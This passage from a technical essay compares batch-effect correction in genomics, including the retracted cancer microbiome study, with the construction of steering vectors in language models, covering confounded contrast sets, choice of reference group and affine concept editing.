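batch average = overall level + batch effect + average group effect in the batch + average noise

Zero-centring subtracts this from each sample in the batch. Leaving out the noise, the result is:

Y − batch average = group effect − average group effect in the batch

The batch effect cancels. If every batch has the same mix of groups, the last term is the same in every batch, so it doesn't affect comparisons between groups. In an unbalanced design, the last term varies, and a batch with many sick samples loses more of the disease effect than a batch with few.

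Suppose a disease raises a gene's reading from 10 to 12. A laboratory measures two batches of 100 samples each, with 80 diseased samples in the first and 20 in the second, and the readings in the second batch are all 1 too high.

| | Healthy | Sick | Batch average | Healthy, centred | Sick, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 (80% sick) | 10 | 12 | 11.6 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Batch 2 (20% sick) | 11 | 13 | 11.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

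Within each batch, sick and healthy samples still differ by 2. But 80% of the sick samples are in batch 1, where their centred value is 0.4, and the other 20% are in batch 2, where it is 1.6. The average over all sick samples is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64. The healthy average is −0.64, so the pooled difference is 1.28 instead of 2.

Leaving the data alone would have been slightly better, since the uncorrected averages are 12.2 for sick samples and 10.8 for healthy ones, a difference of 1.4. Batch 2's measurements are too high, but it has so few sick samples that its average is lower than batch 1's. Centring therefore raises batch 2 by 0.2 relative to batch 1, when it should lower it by 1. If the batch effect were larger than 1.2, centring would have produced a smaller error than leaving the data alone.

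Suppose two batches are the same size, and the share of sick samples is p in one and 1 − p in the other. Centring each batch leaves a fraction 4p(1 − p) of the true difference between sick and healthy samples, whatever the size of the batch effect. That fraction is 100% at p = 0.5, 64% at 0.8 and 36% at 0.9. At p = 1 each batch contains only one group, so centring sets both group averages to zero and removes the disease effect. Collecting more samples in the same proportions doesn't reduce the loss.

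Centring can also create differences between groups that do not differ. Suppose that groups A and B both average 10, group C averages 4, and there is no batch effect. Batch 1 contains 40 samples from A, 10 from B and 50 from C, while batch 2 contains 10 from A and 40 from B. The batch averages are 7 and 10, so centring puts the A and B samples at 3 in batch 1 and 0 in batch 2. Group A now averages 2.4 and group B 0.6, only because more of A's samples share a batch with C. Nygaard and colleagues simulated a case like this, and all three groups appeared significantly different after centring.

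### Measuring overcorrection

Overcorrection means removing biological differences along with the batch effect. It is hard to measure in real data because nobody knows the true differences, so researchers build tests in which they know part of the answer.

Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, randomly labelled each cell in single-cell data sets as batch A or batch B, then ran eight correction methods. There was no batch effect to remove, so a well-calibrated method should have changed almost nothing. In human blood cells, between 154 and 179 genes differed significantly between two cell types before correction, depending on the statistical model. After correction with MNN or Seurat, two popular methods, over 800 did. ComBat kept the grouping of cells into types almost intact, but in gut cells it raised the number of significant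 genes from about 200 to about 1,900 under one statistical model. Antonsson and Melsted recommend only Harmony, which groups similar cells and shifts the batches within each group.

But random batches contain nearly the same mix of cells, so this test cannot reveal losses caused by an unbalanced design. *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation* tests whether normal and perturbed T cells remain distinct after correction, and Harmony did much worse on that test. On a scale where 0 means no overcorrection, Harmony and Seurat scored above 0.35, compared with 0.038 for scCobra, the method the paper introduces. Scanorama scored 0.0, but it also failed to bring cells of the same type together. A method that does nothing cannot overcorrect, so the score means little without a measure of the remaining batch effect.

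*Learning interpretable cellular and gene signature embeddings from single-cell transcriptomic data* uses a more direct test, removing the insulin-producing beta cells from four of five batches of pancreas data. A method that forces the batches to match will then mix the remaining beta cells with other cell types, because the other four batches have no beta cells.

Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, compared how much variance two methods removed from three data sets. ComBat removed 48% from the data set with the strongest batch effect and 49% from the one with the weakest. Harman, their own method, removed 37% and 17% respectively, because it stops correcting when the estimated risk of removing biology reaches a limit set by the user. A statistical test found little sign of any batch effect in the weakest case, so most of the 49% that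 ComBat removed was probably biology or noise, in unknown proportions.

### The cancer microbiome dispute

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) appeared to show that nearly every type of cancer has its own microbes. The researchers searched The Cancer Genome Atlas for genetic material from bacteria and viruses, corrected the counts for batch effects, and trained classifiers to recognise the type of cancer from the corrected counts. Most of the classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate.

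Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and reported two errors. One was in the counts, because many of the supposed microbial fragments were human DNA that matched mislabelled stretches of bacterial genomes. When they filtered out human DNA more thoroughly and used a cleaner database, the average *Streptococcus* count per bladder cancer sample fell from 560,000 to 36.

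The other error was in the batch correction. In Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), Steven Salzberg, the corresponding author of the critique, pointed out that the most important feature for recognising one adrenal cancer was Hepandensovirus, a shrimp virus. Its raw count was zero in all 79 tumours of this type and in all but one of the 17,625 samples. After correction, 71 of the 79 tumours had the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower, so a classifier could recognise the cancer from that number alone.

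Gihawi and colleagues then selected microbes and samples whose raw values were all zero, replaced the zeros with the corrected values and ran the original classifier code. For the median cancer type, the classifier recognised 94% of the tumours. They concluded that the correction had added information about tumour type to the data, though they could not find the faulty step.

The original team replied in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that the correction procedure never received the cancer types. They also trained separate classifiers on the samples from each sequencing centre, and found that raw and corrected data predicted the cancer type equally well. This result is evidence that the correction did not create the whole signal, but it does not test the pooled data, where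 differences between centres matter. The team also reported cancer-specific signals after stricter removal of human DNA.

In June 2024 *Nature*'s editors retracted the original paper with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, expert review confirmed that some findings were affected and that the data no longer supported the corresponding conclusions. The editors did not say which error was decisive. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin later withdrew a study built on the same data because they could not reproduce its results with an updated analysis.

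*Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (Austin and Korem, 2025) showed that a microbe absent from every sample can predict a disease even when no labels have leaked. It used a common transformation that adds a tiny constant to each microbe's share of a sample, divides by the sample's geometric mean and takes the logarithm. The absent microbe's value then depends on the other microbes in the sample, so it differs if one cancer type has a different overall mix. Austin and Korem, who had both contributed to the original team's reply, re-examined four suspicious patterns and found that this effect reproduced three of them.

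Austin and Korem state that this neither validates the original study nor rules out leakage. Salzberg (2025) accepted the theory in *Reply to Austin and Korem* but called the argument a straw man. That seems too dismissive, since the critique had presented the correction error as enough on its own to invalidate the study.

Plain zero-centring could not have produced these patterns from raw counts, because a microbe with only zeros would have stayed at zero. The procedure used here took logarithms and adjusted each count relative to the rest of the sample. Gihawi and colleagues' control is still worth copying in steering. An operator could split examples of a single kind into two random halves, compute the offset between them and check whether steering with it has an effect.

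### What ends up in a steering vector

In batch correction, the analyst's estimate of the nuisance may include some of the effect of interest, whereas in steering, the operator's estimate of the effect of interest may include a nuisance.

Suppose that showing the target behaviour adds a vector t to an activation, and that some other feature, such as length, adds a vector n. Let p be the share of positive examples with the nuisance feature and q the share of negative examples with it. The positive average is then base + t + p·n, and the negative average is base + q·n. Subtracting gives the offset:

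v = t + (p − q)·n

Suppose 90% of the warm replies in a contrast set are long, but only 30% of the cold ones are. The offset then contains the whole effect of warmth and 0.6 of the effect of length. If warmth shifts an activation by 2 on one coordinate and length shifts it by 5 on another, the offset is (2, 3), which is larger for length than for warmth. A coefficient of 3 turns it into (6, 9), which shifts the activation on the length coordinate almost twice as far as the full difference between a short reply and a long one.

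A feature contributes to the offset only to the extent that it is more common in one group than the other, so a feature that every example has cancels. Using the same questions in both groups cancels the topics of the questions, but the answers may still differ in length.

*Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) averaged GPT-2-XL's activations over stories about sports, subtracted the average for general text and looked up which words the resulting offset favoured. They included "swirling" and "clenched", which suggest fiction more than sport. Subtracting the average for stories of many genres instead gave "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". Every sports example was a story, but most general text is not, so the first subtraction left much of the story effect in the offset. The evidence is anecdotal, as the author acknowledges.

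### Confounded vectors in language models

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a nuisance into the training data. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench and sorted the training examples into five topics. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size took about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed each offset by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for the target concept.

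The skewed topics lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The offset had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic, so that direction accounted for about 72% of the offset's squared length. Removing the component along that direction from the offset raised the score to 0.583, which suggests that the planted topic caused nearly all of the drop.

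That repair requires topic labels, but Xenos and colleagues also developed a method that works without them. It finds directions along which activations for the target concept vary more than activations for the other concepts, and keeps only the part of the offset that lies along those directions. With the skewed examples, it scored 0.543. It also beat an ordinary difference in means on standard benchmarks in all 12 combinations of model and task. We can't tell from those gains how badly confounded ordinary steering vectors are, because the method may also remove other kinds of noise.

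*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a case where the nuisance variable was the answer label. Yuan and Vlachos gave a small Llama model pairs of statements and asked whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The model always answered "entailment", even for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". They computed an offset from the difference between successful and failed cases, but success and failure coincided almost perfectly with the answer label. The offset could therefore work by favouring one label, without improving the model's reasoning.

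When Yuan and Vlachos added the offset only to problems that involved a contradiction, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. When they added it to problems that the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now labelled problems as contradictions when they weren't. Directly raising the probability of the "contradiction" label had much the same effect as adding the offset. An offset from principal component analysis, another way to extract a direction from the same examples, lowered accuracy to 44.2%, so the fault was not specific to averaging. In a larger Qwen model, adding an offset reduced the number of "contradiction" answers and raised accuracy on the same kind of problem from 45% to 74%. A confounded offset can therefore look like an improvement if the label it favours happens to be correct.

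Different contrast sets can also give very different offsets for the same behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun compared seven types of training prompt on 36 behaviours. The prompts differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Cosine similarities between the resulting offsets ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this difference arises because a model about to produce an answer is doing something different from one that has just received it.

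Yet all seven types of offset steered about equally well on average, and none was consistently the best. With each type, between 29% and 43% of the test questions moved in the wrong direction. Behaviours that responded well to one type usually responded well to the others, although the questions that responded often differed. Braun concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts are unlikely to fix it.

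This result suggests that confounding doesn't explain every failure. If two offsets of equal length each combined the same target effect with unrelated nuisance effects, a cosine of 0.07 would mean that the target effect made up only 7% of each offset's squared length. The other 93% apparently made little difference to average performance. But the test measured only the model's preference between two fixed answers, so it would have missed a change in the tone or length of the model's responses.

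Braun's comparison also shows a weakness in one warning sign from the previous section, disagreement between the individual differences. When the prompts had instructions and no prefilled answer, the differences agreed so well that, for most behaviours, an offset from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the offset from the full set. These offsets still steered no better than the rest, probably because every positive prompt contained an instruction to show the behaviour and every negative prompt an instruction to avoid it. The wording of the instructions would then contribute to every difference in the same way, so the differences would agree whether or not they captured the behaviour.

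Good separation between the groups does not guarantee that the offset captures only the intended concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that linear classifiers often recognise a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it. Those classifiers had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so equal group sizes do not ensure that the accompanying features are balanced between the groups.

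### Balancing the examples or estimating both effects

The surest remedy is to choose the examples so that p equals q. In multiple-choice prompts, if the answer that shows the behaviour is always A, the offset contains the full difference between the letters A and B. Counterbalancing puts that answer under A in half of the pairs and under B in the other half, so each letter appears equally often in both groups and its effect cancels. For warmth and length, an operator could write a long and a short version of every warm and every cold reply.

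If the examples already exist, the operator can discard some of them to balance the lengths. Suppose 90 of 100 warm replies and 30 of 100 cold replies are long. Keeping 30 long and 10 short replies from each group balances the lengths but leaves only 80 of the 200 examples.

Estimating the target and nuisance effects together uses all 200. The operator compares warm and cold replies among the long replies, does the same among the short ones, and takes a weighted average of the two differences. If the additive model holds, each difference estimates t without any of n. Genomics analysts do the same with a two-way analysis of variance, which compares groups within each batch. In the disease example, both batches give the correct difference of 2.

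Nygaard and colleagues give the best weight for a subset as ab/(a + b), where a and b are the numbers of examples from the two groups. This is 22.5 for the long replies and 8.75 for the short ones, a total of 31.25. A balanced set of 200 would have a total of 50, so the unbalanced set is as informative as 125 balanced examples. That is better than the 80 left after discarding examples, but the imbalance still loses information, which is one reason Nygaard and colleagues recommend a balanced design from the start. Joint estimation can also lead to false confidence if researchers later analyze the corrected data as though they had never needed correction.

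Both remedies work only for nuisance variables that the operator has thought of and can label. Balancing length does not correct for formality if the warm replies are also more casual. Joint estimation also requires length to have the same effect in warm and cold replies.

### Why complete confounding defeats both remedies

If every warm reply is long and every cold reply is short, then p is 1, q is 0 and the offset is t + n. The operator cannot balance the lengths by discarding examples, because there are no short warm replies or long cold ones to keep. Joint estimation fails for the same reason. Neither the long replies nor the short ones include both warm and cold examples to compare, so both groups get zero weight.

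No statistical method can separate the two effects from these examples alone. Adding any vector to t and subtracting it from n leaves the sum unchanged, so every such pair of values fits the data equally well. More examples of the same kind only make the estimate of the sum more precise. Oytam and colleagues describe the same problem in genomics. When each batch contains only one treatment, the measured difference is the treatment difference plus the batch difference, and the batch difference is typically much larger.

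Zero-centring each batch assumes that the whole difference between batch means is due to the batch and none of it to the treatment. Using a difference in mean activations as the offset similarly assumes that the whole difference is due to the target behaviour. We can't use the data to test either assumption.

The method of Xenos and colleagues probably cannot solve this problem either, because it identifies a nuisance by its variation among the examples of other concepts. If none of those examples are long, the method will treat length as a distinctive part of warmth.

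Information from outside the confounded comparison can help. *Condition‐Associated Pattern Extraction and Recovery From Multi‐Condition Single‐Cell RNA‐seq Data With CAPER* describes a genomics method, CellANOVA, that estimates batch effects from control samples, such as samples from healthy people, and then removes those effects from all the samples. A steering operator could similarly estimate n from long and short replies with a neutral tone, then subtract it from the offset. This assumes that length affects neutral and warm replies in the same way.

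An operator who knows the direction of the nuisance but not its size could instead remove everything along that direction, as Yuan and Vlachos suggest doing with the directions that favour particular answer labels. This works perfectly only if the target effect has no component in that direction. Suppose the target effect t is (2, 1) and the nuisance n is (0, 5), so the confounded offset is (2, 6). Subtracting n gives (2, 1), the correct answer. Removing everything along the second coordinate gives (2, 0), which also loses part of the target effect.

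## How much does the result depend on the reference group?

An offset is the average of a target group minus the average of a reference group, so the operator has to choose both. Suppose the operator keeps the target and replaces the reference group R1 with another group, R2. The target's average cancels when we compare the two offsets:

new offset − old offset = μ_R1 − μ_R2

Switching the reference therefore adds the same vector to every target's offset. If an operator has built offsets for twenty story genres against one reference, all twenty change by that vector.

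*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice of reference group with film reviews. To find the direction of positive sentiment, one can compare "This film is wonderful" with its opposite, "This film is awful", or with a sentence that expresses no opinion, "This film lasts two hours".

Suppose that activations have two coordinates, one for how favourable a sentence is and one for how opinionated it is. Positive sentences average (7, 4), negative ones (3, 4) and neutral ones (5, 1). With the negative sentences as the reference, the offset is (4, 0), which only makes text more favourable. With the neutral sentences as the reference, the offset is (2, 3), which makes text more favourable and, to a greater degree, more opinionated. The two offsets point about 56 degrees apart. The second minus the first is (−2, 3),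 which equals the negative average minus the neutral average, in line with the formula.

Neither offset is wrong. The first suits an operator who wants kinder reviews. An operator who wants the model to express opinions of any kind should instead average the positive and negative sentences together and subtract the neutral average, which gives (0, 3). *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) describes an experiment on strengthening sentiment in general. An offset from negative to positive had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts but only 0.16 on negative ones, because it suppressed negative sentiment.

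Unlike changing the reference group, subtracting the same constant from every activation does not change the offset. As *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out, both averages shift equally, so the constant cancels when we take their difference.

### Pooled and fixed references in genomics

When batch correction only shifts each batch's average onto the reference average, choosing a different reference moves every corrected sample by the same vector, so comparisons between samples don't change. The choice matters when the correction also rescales the batches, or when somebody applies a rule fixed in advance, such as a diagnostic cut-off, to the corrected samples.

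Ordinary ComBat uses all the batches as its reference. It adjusts each gene in each batch towards an overall average estimated from every sample, and that average changes whenever a batch is added. Suppose a gene averages 10 in one batch and 14 in another, with 50 samples in each. The overall average is 12, so a patient's sample that measured 10 moves to 12. Adding a third batch of 100 samples that average 20 raises the overall average to 16, and the same sample now moves to 16. If a test counts values above 13 as positive, the patient's result changes from negative to positive although nobody has measured the patient again. Zhang and colleagues call this "set bias".

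The reference-batch version of ComBat adjusts every other batch to match one that stays fixed, so new batches can be added later without changing the earlier results. This suits studies that derive a predictive signature (a list of genes whose activity indicates, for example, how a tumour will respond to a drug) from one data set and apply it to others.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data. The first batch had six samples with little noise, and half of its 200 genes responded to the activation of a biological pathway. The second had 600 very noisy samples. Before correction, a clustering algorithm correctly sorted all the genes in the first batch into responsive and unresponsive ones. After ordinary ComBat, it sorted only 54.5% correctly, where the minimum possible score was 50%. The 600 noisy samples dominated the overall variance estimate, so ComBat inflated the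 noise in the six good samples to match. With the first batch as the reference, accuracy in that batch stayed at 100%. Accuracy for the two batches combined was 91%, compared with 64.5% after ordinary ComBat. These results are optimistic because both versions of ComBat were given the true level of pathway activation for each sample. Without that information, the signal was less clear in both batches.

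The second test used real data on EGFR, a gene for a growth-factor receptor involved in breast cancer. Zhang and colleagues corrected the training data once together with a set of breast cancer cell lines and once together with a set of tumours, and derived a 50-gene signature each time. They then checked how well the predicted EGFR activity correlated with the measured amount of EGFR protein:

| Method | Genes shared by the two signatures | Correlation in cell lines | Correlation in tumours |
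|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ComBat | 20 of 50 | 0.316 | 0.132 |
| Mean-only ComBat | 44 of 50 | 0.331 | −0.042 |
| Reference-batch ComBat | 50 of 50 | 0.442 | 0.299 |
| Frozen SVA (a rival method) | 50 of 50 | 0.115 | 0.092 |

Reference-batch ComBat guarantees perfect overlap because it never changes the training data. The correlations are better evidence that the method helps, although they concern a single pathway. A stable signature doesn't necessarily predict well. Frozen SVA also produced the same signature twice, but its predictions were the worst in the cell lines and poor in the tumours.

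### When the reference batch is unrepresentative

When every other batch is corrected to match a fixed reference, they all take on the reference's peculiarities. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *A novel batch effect correction framework for robust integration of high-variance data*, object that the analyst's choice of reference batch is subjective and that the quality of the correction depends on how representative that batch is. This could go wrong in one of their data sets, where one batch has 52 colorectal cancer samples and no normal ones, and another has 24 of each.

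Suppose a gene measures 10 in normal tissue and 14 in cancer, and there is no batch effect. The mixed batch averages 12 and the cancer batch 14. If an analyst used the cancer batch as the reference and didn't tell the method which samples were cancerous, the method would add 2 to every sample in the mixed batch, raising its normal samples to 12 and its cancer samples to 16. An analyst who knew the tissue type of each sample could prevent this error by including tissue type as a covariate.

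Liu and colleagues propose GIR-Combat, which builds a virtual reference batch instead of choosing a real one. It first finds mutual nearest neighbours, which are pairs of samples from two batches that are each among the other's closest matches. The samples in a pair are probably of the same biological type, so the difference between them estimates the batch effect. The method corrects the second batch with a weighted average of these differences, merges the two batches and repeats the process with the next batch. The merged data serve as the reference when ComBat corrects the original data, and are then discarded.

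They scored each method on how well it mixed the batches while keeping biological groups apart. GIR-Combat had the highest score on all five real data sets. On the colorectal data, for example, it scored 0.575 and the next best method scored 0.531. Harmony was slightly ahead in all three simulations. The comparison may favour GIR-Combat because it uses labels or clusters for the biological groups, and the score is higher when those groups stay apart. GIR-Combat also needs batches that share some groups. If a cell type exists in only one batch, its nearest neighbours in the other batch are cells of a different type, and the differences between them are not batch effects.

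### Reference samples that every batch shares

A laboratory can avoid guessing which samples correspond by measuring the same material in every batch. The Quartet Project supplies such material from cell lines of a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides each measurement by the value for the reference material in the same batch. On a logarithmic scale, division becomes subtraction, so this is again a fixed offset for each batch. The offset depends only on the reference material, not on which patients are in the batch.

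That makes it useful even under complete confounding. Suppose a disease raises a gene's level from 10 to 12 on a logarithmic scale, all the sick patients are in batch 1, and all the healthy ones are in batch 2, where measurements are 1 too high. The measurements are then 12 for the sick patients and 11 for the healthy ones. If the reference material measures 5 in batch 1, it measures 6 in batch 2. Subtracting the reference from each gives 7 and 5. The difference of 2 is correct, whereas zero-centring would have removed it.

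Yu and colleagues tested this with one twin as the reference and the other three family members as the groups to tell apart. In a balanced design, clustering software assigned every sample to the right person after either zero-centring or ComBat. When each batch contained only one person's samples, it did about as well as chance after either correction. The ratio method worked in both designs. Two other methods, SVA and RUVs, also handled confounding in several tests, though less consistently. An earlier simulation by another group found that strong confounding made every method worse, including the ratio method.

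The test was probably easier than most real studies, because the reference was a close relative of every study group and the identical twin of one. The reference material must also express the genes of interest, so a female cell line cannot be used to calibrate male-specific genes. The laboratory has to include the material from the start, which adds about 3% to the cost for three reference samples on a plate of 96. The correction also assumes that a batch affects the reference and the patients' samples equally, so it would fail if batch and sample type interacted.

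A steering operator could use a similar control by measuring how length changes the activations for neutral replies and subtracting that change from the offset. The same approach could remove the effect of a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) if the warm replies came from one prompt and the cold replies from another. But it would also remove any warmth that the prompt adds to the activations for neutral text, which the operator may want to keep.

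### Subtracting a broad average

In steering, the reference is often the opposite of the target. Many targets have no opposite, however. It is unclear what to subtract from a fantasy story. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* subtracts the average over a broad sample of the kind of text on which the model trained. It treats each activation as a sum:

activation = amount of the behaviour × f + b + noise

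Here f is the direction of the behaviour and b is a vector common to all activations. The average over fantasy stories contains both f and b, and the broad average is roughly b, so subtracting the broad average from the fantasy average leaves roughly f.

The common part can be very large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the overall average in GPT-2 has a length of 35 at the first layer and 379 at the last. At the last layer, the averages for individual tokens typically lie only about 0.3 times that length from the overall average. Using a raw average as the offset amounts to choosing the zero vector as the reference, so most of the offset would be b.

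In the mean-centring experiments, researchers averaged GPT-2-XL's activations separately for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up the top words for each average. Without centring, the top five words were the same for all three genres and included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the top words included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, and "victorious" and "cheering" for sports.

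In another experiment, they tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on six small tasks such as naming a country's capital. Adding a centred vector at layer 15 gave 45.7% accuracy, compared with 29.2% for an uncentred one. Most of the gain came from two of the tasks, and centring did not help at every layer. The researchers had expected centring to help most where activations lay furthest from zero, but their measurements did not support this.

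These results show that a broad average is a better reference than zero, but they give less evidence on whether it is better than an opposite. The one direct comparison concerned toxic comments, where a centred vector for "loving" text reduced toxicity more than Turner and colleagues' vector from "Love" and "Hate". The centred vector came from a whole data set and the other from one pair of prompts, so the reference was not the only difference. Subtracting a broad average also left much of the story effect in the sports offset described earlier. The method is still used, for example in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), which subtracts the average over 100 baseline words to isolate the meaning of a single word.

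Set bias can arise here too. Xenos and colleagues used the average over all the concepts in their collection as the reference. If a collection has ten equally common concepts and an operator adds an eleventh that is just as common, the reference moves one eleventh of the way towards the new concept, and every existing offset changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Operators who want to compare offsets computed at different times should therefore keep the reference fixed, as reference-batch ComBat does.

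The source of the examples matters as well as their type. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) applied the same difference-in-means recipe to seven data sets of refused and answered requests, and measured how often each offset could switch a model from refusing to answering, or the reverse, at one or more of the coefficients tried. On one model, this score ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the data sets. Both groups of examples changed with the data set, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference group.

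Bodin and colleagues also give a formula for the error that unsuitable examples add to the offset. This error enters the offset in the same way as a nuisance feature. If 30% of the reference group, but none of the target group, comes from another source whose activations differ on average by (0, 5), the offset is wrong by (0, −1.5).

### Resetting to a reference level

So far, the reference has only determined which vector to add. Plain addition then ignores where each activation starts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* introduces affine concept editing (ACE), which first moves every activation to a reference level along the offset and then adds the offset:

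h′ = h − P(h) + P(μ_ref) + a·v

P(h) is the component of the activation h along the offset v, and P(μ_ref) is the same component of the reference average. The part of h at right angles to v does not change.

A simpler method, directional ablation, stops after subtracting P(h), which sets the component to zero. The paper argues that zero is not a meaningful baseline, because typical activations are often far from it and because a model's usual level of a behaviour is rarely "none". Suppose that, along the offset, activations average 6 when a behaviour is absent and 10 when it is present. The table shows what each method does to one activation that starts at 6 and another that starts at 9:

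| Method | Starts at 6 | Starts at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, coefficient 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| ACE, coefficient 0 | 6 | 6 |
| ACE, coefficient 1 | 10 | 10 |

Plain addition pushes the second activation well past the target because it already expressed most of the behaviour. Ablation moves both activations to a value far below either group's average. ACE moves both to the average for "absent" or "present", depending on the coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, the final level is the target's average whichever reference group is used, so the reference affects only the direction of v.

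The researchers tested ACE on ten open-weight models with harmful and harmless requests. They varied the coefficient, and another language model judged whether each response was a refusal. If the coefficient fully controlled the behaviour, the refusal rate would be the same for both kinds of request. ACE came closer to this than plain addition, even on models where no method gave full control. It also produced coherent text on a recurrent network (a different design from most language models), where directional ablation produced nonsense.

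The control was still imperfect. On Llama 3 8B, coefficients of −0.5 and 1.5 worked better than the theoretical values of 0 and 1. LEACE, a more sophisticated method of erasing the original component, did not help in preliminary tests and often made the results worse. The researchers also chose the layer for each model by inspecting the results, and a poor choice led to no effect or to nonsense.

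Later work found that the advantage depends on the behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on three main models. It scored each method by dividing the improvement in the target behaviour by the typical change in other behaviours. For reducing refusals, ACE scored between 6.0 and 9.7, while plain addition stayed below 1. For reducing hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), ACE scored between −1.0 and 1.2. For reducing social bias, it scored between 2.0 and 4.2, lower than directional ablation on every model.

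The methods in that comparison differed in more than their reference level. Siu and colleagues applied ablation throughout the network but ACE at a single layer, and they computed the offset for plain addition from multiple-choice prompts. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much the reference level contributed.

A reference level also doesn't fix a poor direction. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that the offset at the last layer of some models pointed partly along the component common to all text. In those models, resetting to a reference level changed many more ordinary answers than removing this component from the offset did.

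### What a fixed level erases

The inputs that started at 6 and 9 both end at 10 under ACE. If the difference between them was an error, this is an improvement. But the difference may be appropriate, as when a model writes a condolence letter more warmly than a bug report. Setting warmth to a fixed level removes that difference from the activations along the offset's direction. It also removes any other variation in that direction, including variation from nuisance features that the contrast set did not balance.

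In the refusal experiment, perfect control would mean that the model refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones. This is useful for testing whether a direction controls refusal, but someone building a safer assistant would want the two rates to be as far apart as possible. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* says that a fixed level may or may not be desirable, and that plain addition may be preferable when the aim is only to bias a model towards a behaviour.

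There are also options between the two. An operator could move activations to the target level and keep a fraction s of each one's original distance from the reference level:

new level = target level + s × (old level − reference level)

With a coefficient of 1, this is plain addition when s = 1 and ACE when s = 0. With s = 0.5, the two inputs would end up at 10 and 11.5, which limits the overshoot but preserves their order. Choosing s means judging how much of the variation is legitimate, and the right amount may differ between inputs.

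Reference-batch ComBat never reduces s to zero. It moves and rescales a batch to match the reference but keeps the batch's samples distinct, because the analyst wants to study the differences between them.

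## What if the right offset differs from one input to another?

A fixed offset cannot suit every input if there is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Warmth might raise some coordinate of the activation in long replies and lower it in short ones, for example. In the genomics version of the model, an interaction adds a term that depends on the group and the batch together:

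Y = overall level + group effect + batch effect + interaction(group, batch) + noise

Suppose that inputs come in two types, A and B, which need the changes d_A and d_B. If each type makes up the same share of both groups in the contrast set, the difference in means is an average weighted by those shares:

v = p_A·d_A + p_B·d_B

Suppose the right offset on some coordinate is +3 for type A inputs and −1 for type B inputs, and 75% of the examples are type A. The average offset is then 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2. Adding it leaves type A inputs 1 short of their target. Type B inputs move up by 2 when they should move down by 1, so they end up 3 away from their target, compared with 1 before steering.

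Collecting more examples doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 2 more precise. Changing the coefficient doesn't help either. A coefficient of 1.5 corrects type A exactly but leaves type B off by 4. An offset of +2 already gives the lowest average squared error possible with a fixed offset, which is 3.

The offset also depends on the mix of examples. It is +1 for an equal split and zero if only a quarter are type A. An operator who got zero might conclude that the model doesn't represent the behaviour at this layer, even though every input needs a correction.

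Balancing the contrast set corrects for nuisance features but does not solve this problem. If half of the warm replies and half of the cold ones are long, the effect of length cancels, but the offset is still the average of warmth's effects in long and short replies.

### Batch effects that differ by cell type

A laboratory that takes too long to process its samples might damage fragile cells more than sturdy ones, and the batch effect would then depend on the cell type. Zero-centring and ComBat estimate one shift per gene for each batch, which averages the effect over cell types. According to *Data normalization for addressing the challenges in the analysis*, a review of single-cell methods, regression methods such as ComBat tend to overcorrect when the mix of cell types differs between batches. But when the batch effect itself depends on the cell type, a single shift causes errors even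 if the mixes are identical.

scGen deals with this by computing an offset for each labelled cell type. Mutual-nearest-neighbour correction, the source of the pairing step in GIR-Combat, does something similar without labels. Each cell receives a weighted average of the differences between paired cells in which nearby pairs count most, so an immune cell takes its offset mainly from pairs of immune cells.

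According to *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, the method assumes that the batches share at least one cell type, and that the batch effect is smaller than the biological differences and at right angles to them. The second assumption may not always hold, according to the same paper, but the software lets users check it.

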